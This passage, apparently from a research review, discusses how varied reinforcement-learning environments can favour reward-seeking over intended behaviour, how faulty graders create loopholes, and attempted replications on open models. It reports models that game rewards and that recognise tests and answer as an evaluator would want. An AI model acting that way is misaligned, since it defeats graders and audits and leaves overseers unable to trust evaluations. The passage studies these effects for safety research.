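The general strategy gains from every round, while each local habit gains only from rounds in its own environment. The local habit keeps its thousandfold lead when there is one environment, but the general strategy ends about 500 times ahead when there are 20. *Physics of RL* reports a comparable result from a toy model, in which reward-seeking could start out much rarer and still take over if training was varied enough. On logarithmic scales, the variety needed for takeover plotted against the starting probability was roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability required about the same proportional increase in variety.

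But trying to do what the developer intended is also a general strategy. It works in every environment with a sound grader, so variety should strengthen it over local habits just as much. This may be why varied safety training helped at Anthropic. Which of the two general strategies becomes dominant then depends on how common each was at the start and on the tasks where they earn different rewards, mainly those with faulty graders. If developers add environments faster than they can secure the graders, variety brings more loopholes and favours reward-seeking. If the new graders are sound, training rewards both strategies equally, and the starting point matters more. On this reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues' approach of teaching values before reinforcement learning would complement patching, since it makes the better strategy more common at the start.

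The same ambiguity affects tests of whether a correction generalised. However broad an audit is, a reward-seeking model that recognises it would do well in every situation it covers. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised even tests for reward-seeking as tests, and chose the answer they thought an evaluator would want.

### Attempts at outside replication

Two groups outside the large companies have repeated parts of this work on open models, with mixed results. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a training course project, applied the method of Højmark and colleagues to Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It did not reproduce the rise in reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in amount or kind, so the result doesn't refute the original finding, but it does show that reinforcement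 learning doesn't always produce the effect.

*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) tested a more hopeful finding reported by OpenAI, that rewarding good traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved behaviour on many other tests. OpenAI's environments and data were not public, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own and trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 512 attempts per step. The model improved in subject areas left out of its training and on general alignment benchmarks, and it was harder to corrupt with instructions to play a harmful character.

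The same training had much weaker effects on the other models they tried. They suspect that their generated examples weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. The first explanation fits the experiments at Anthropic, where the benefit of the advice data nearly vanished without the final step of rewriting the answers.
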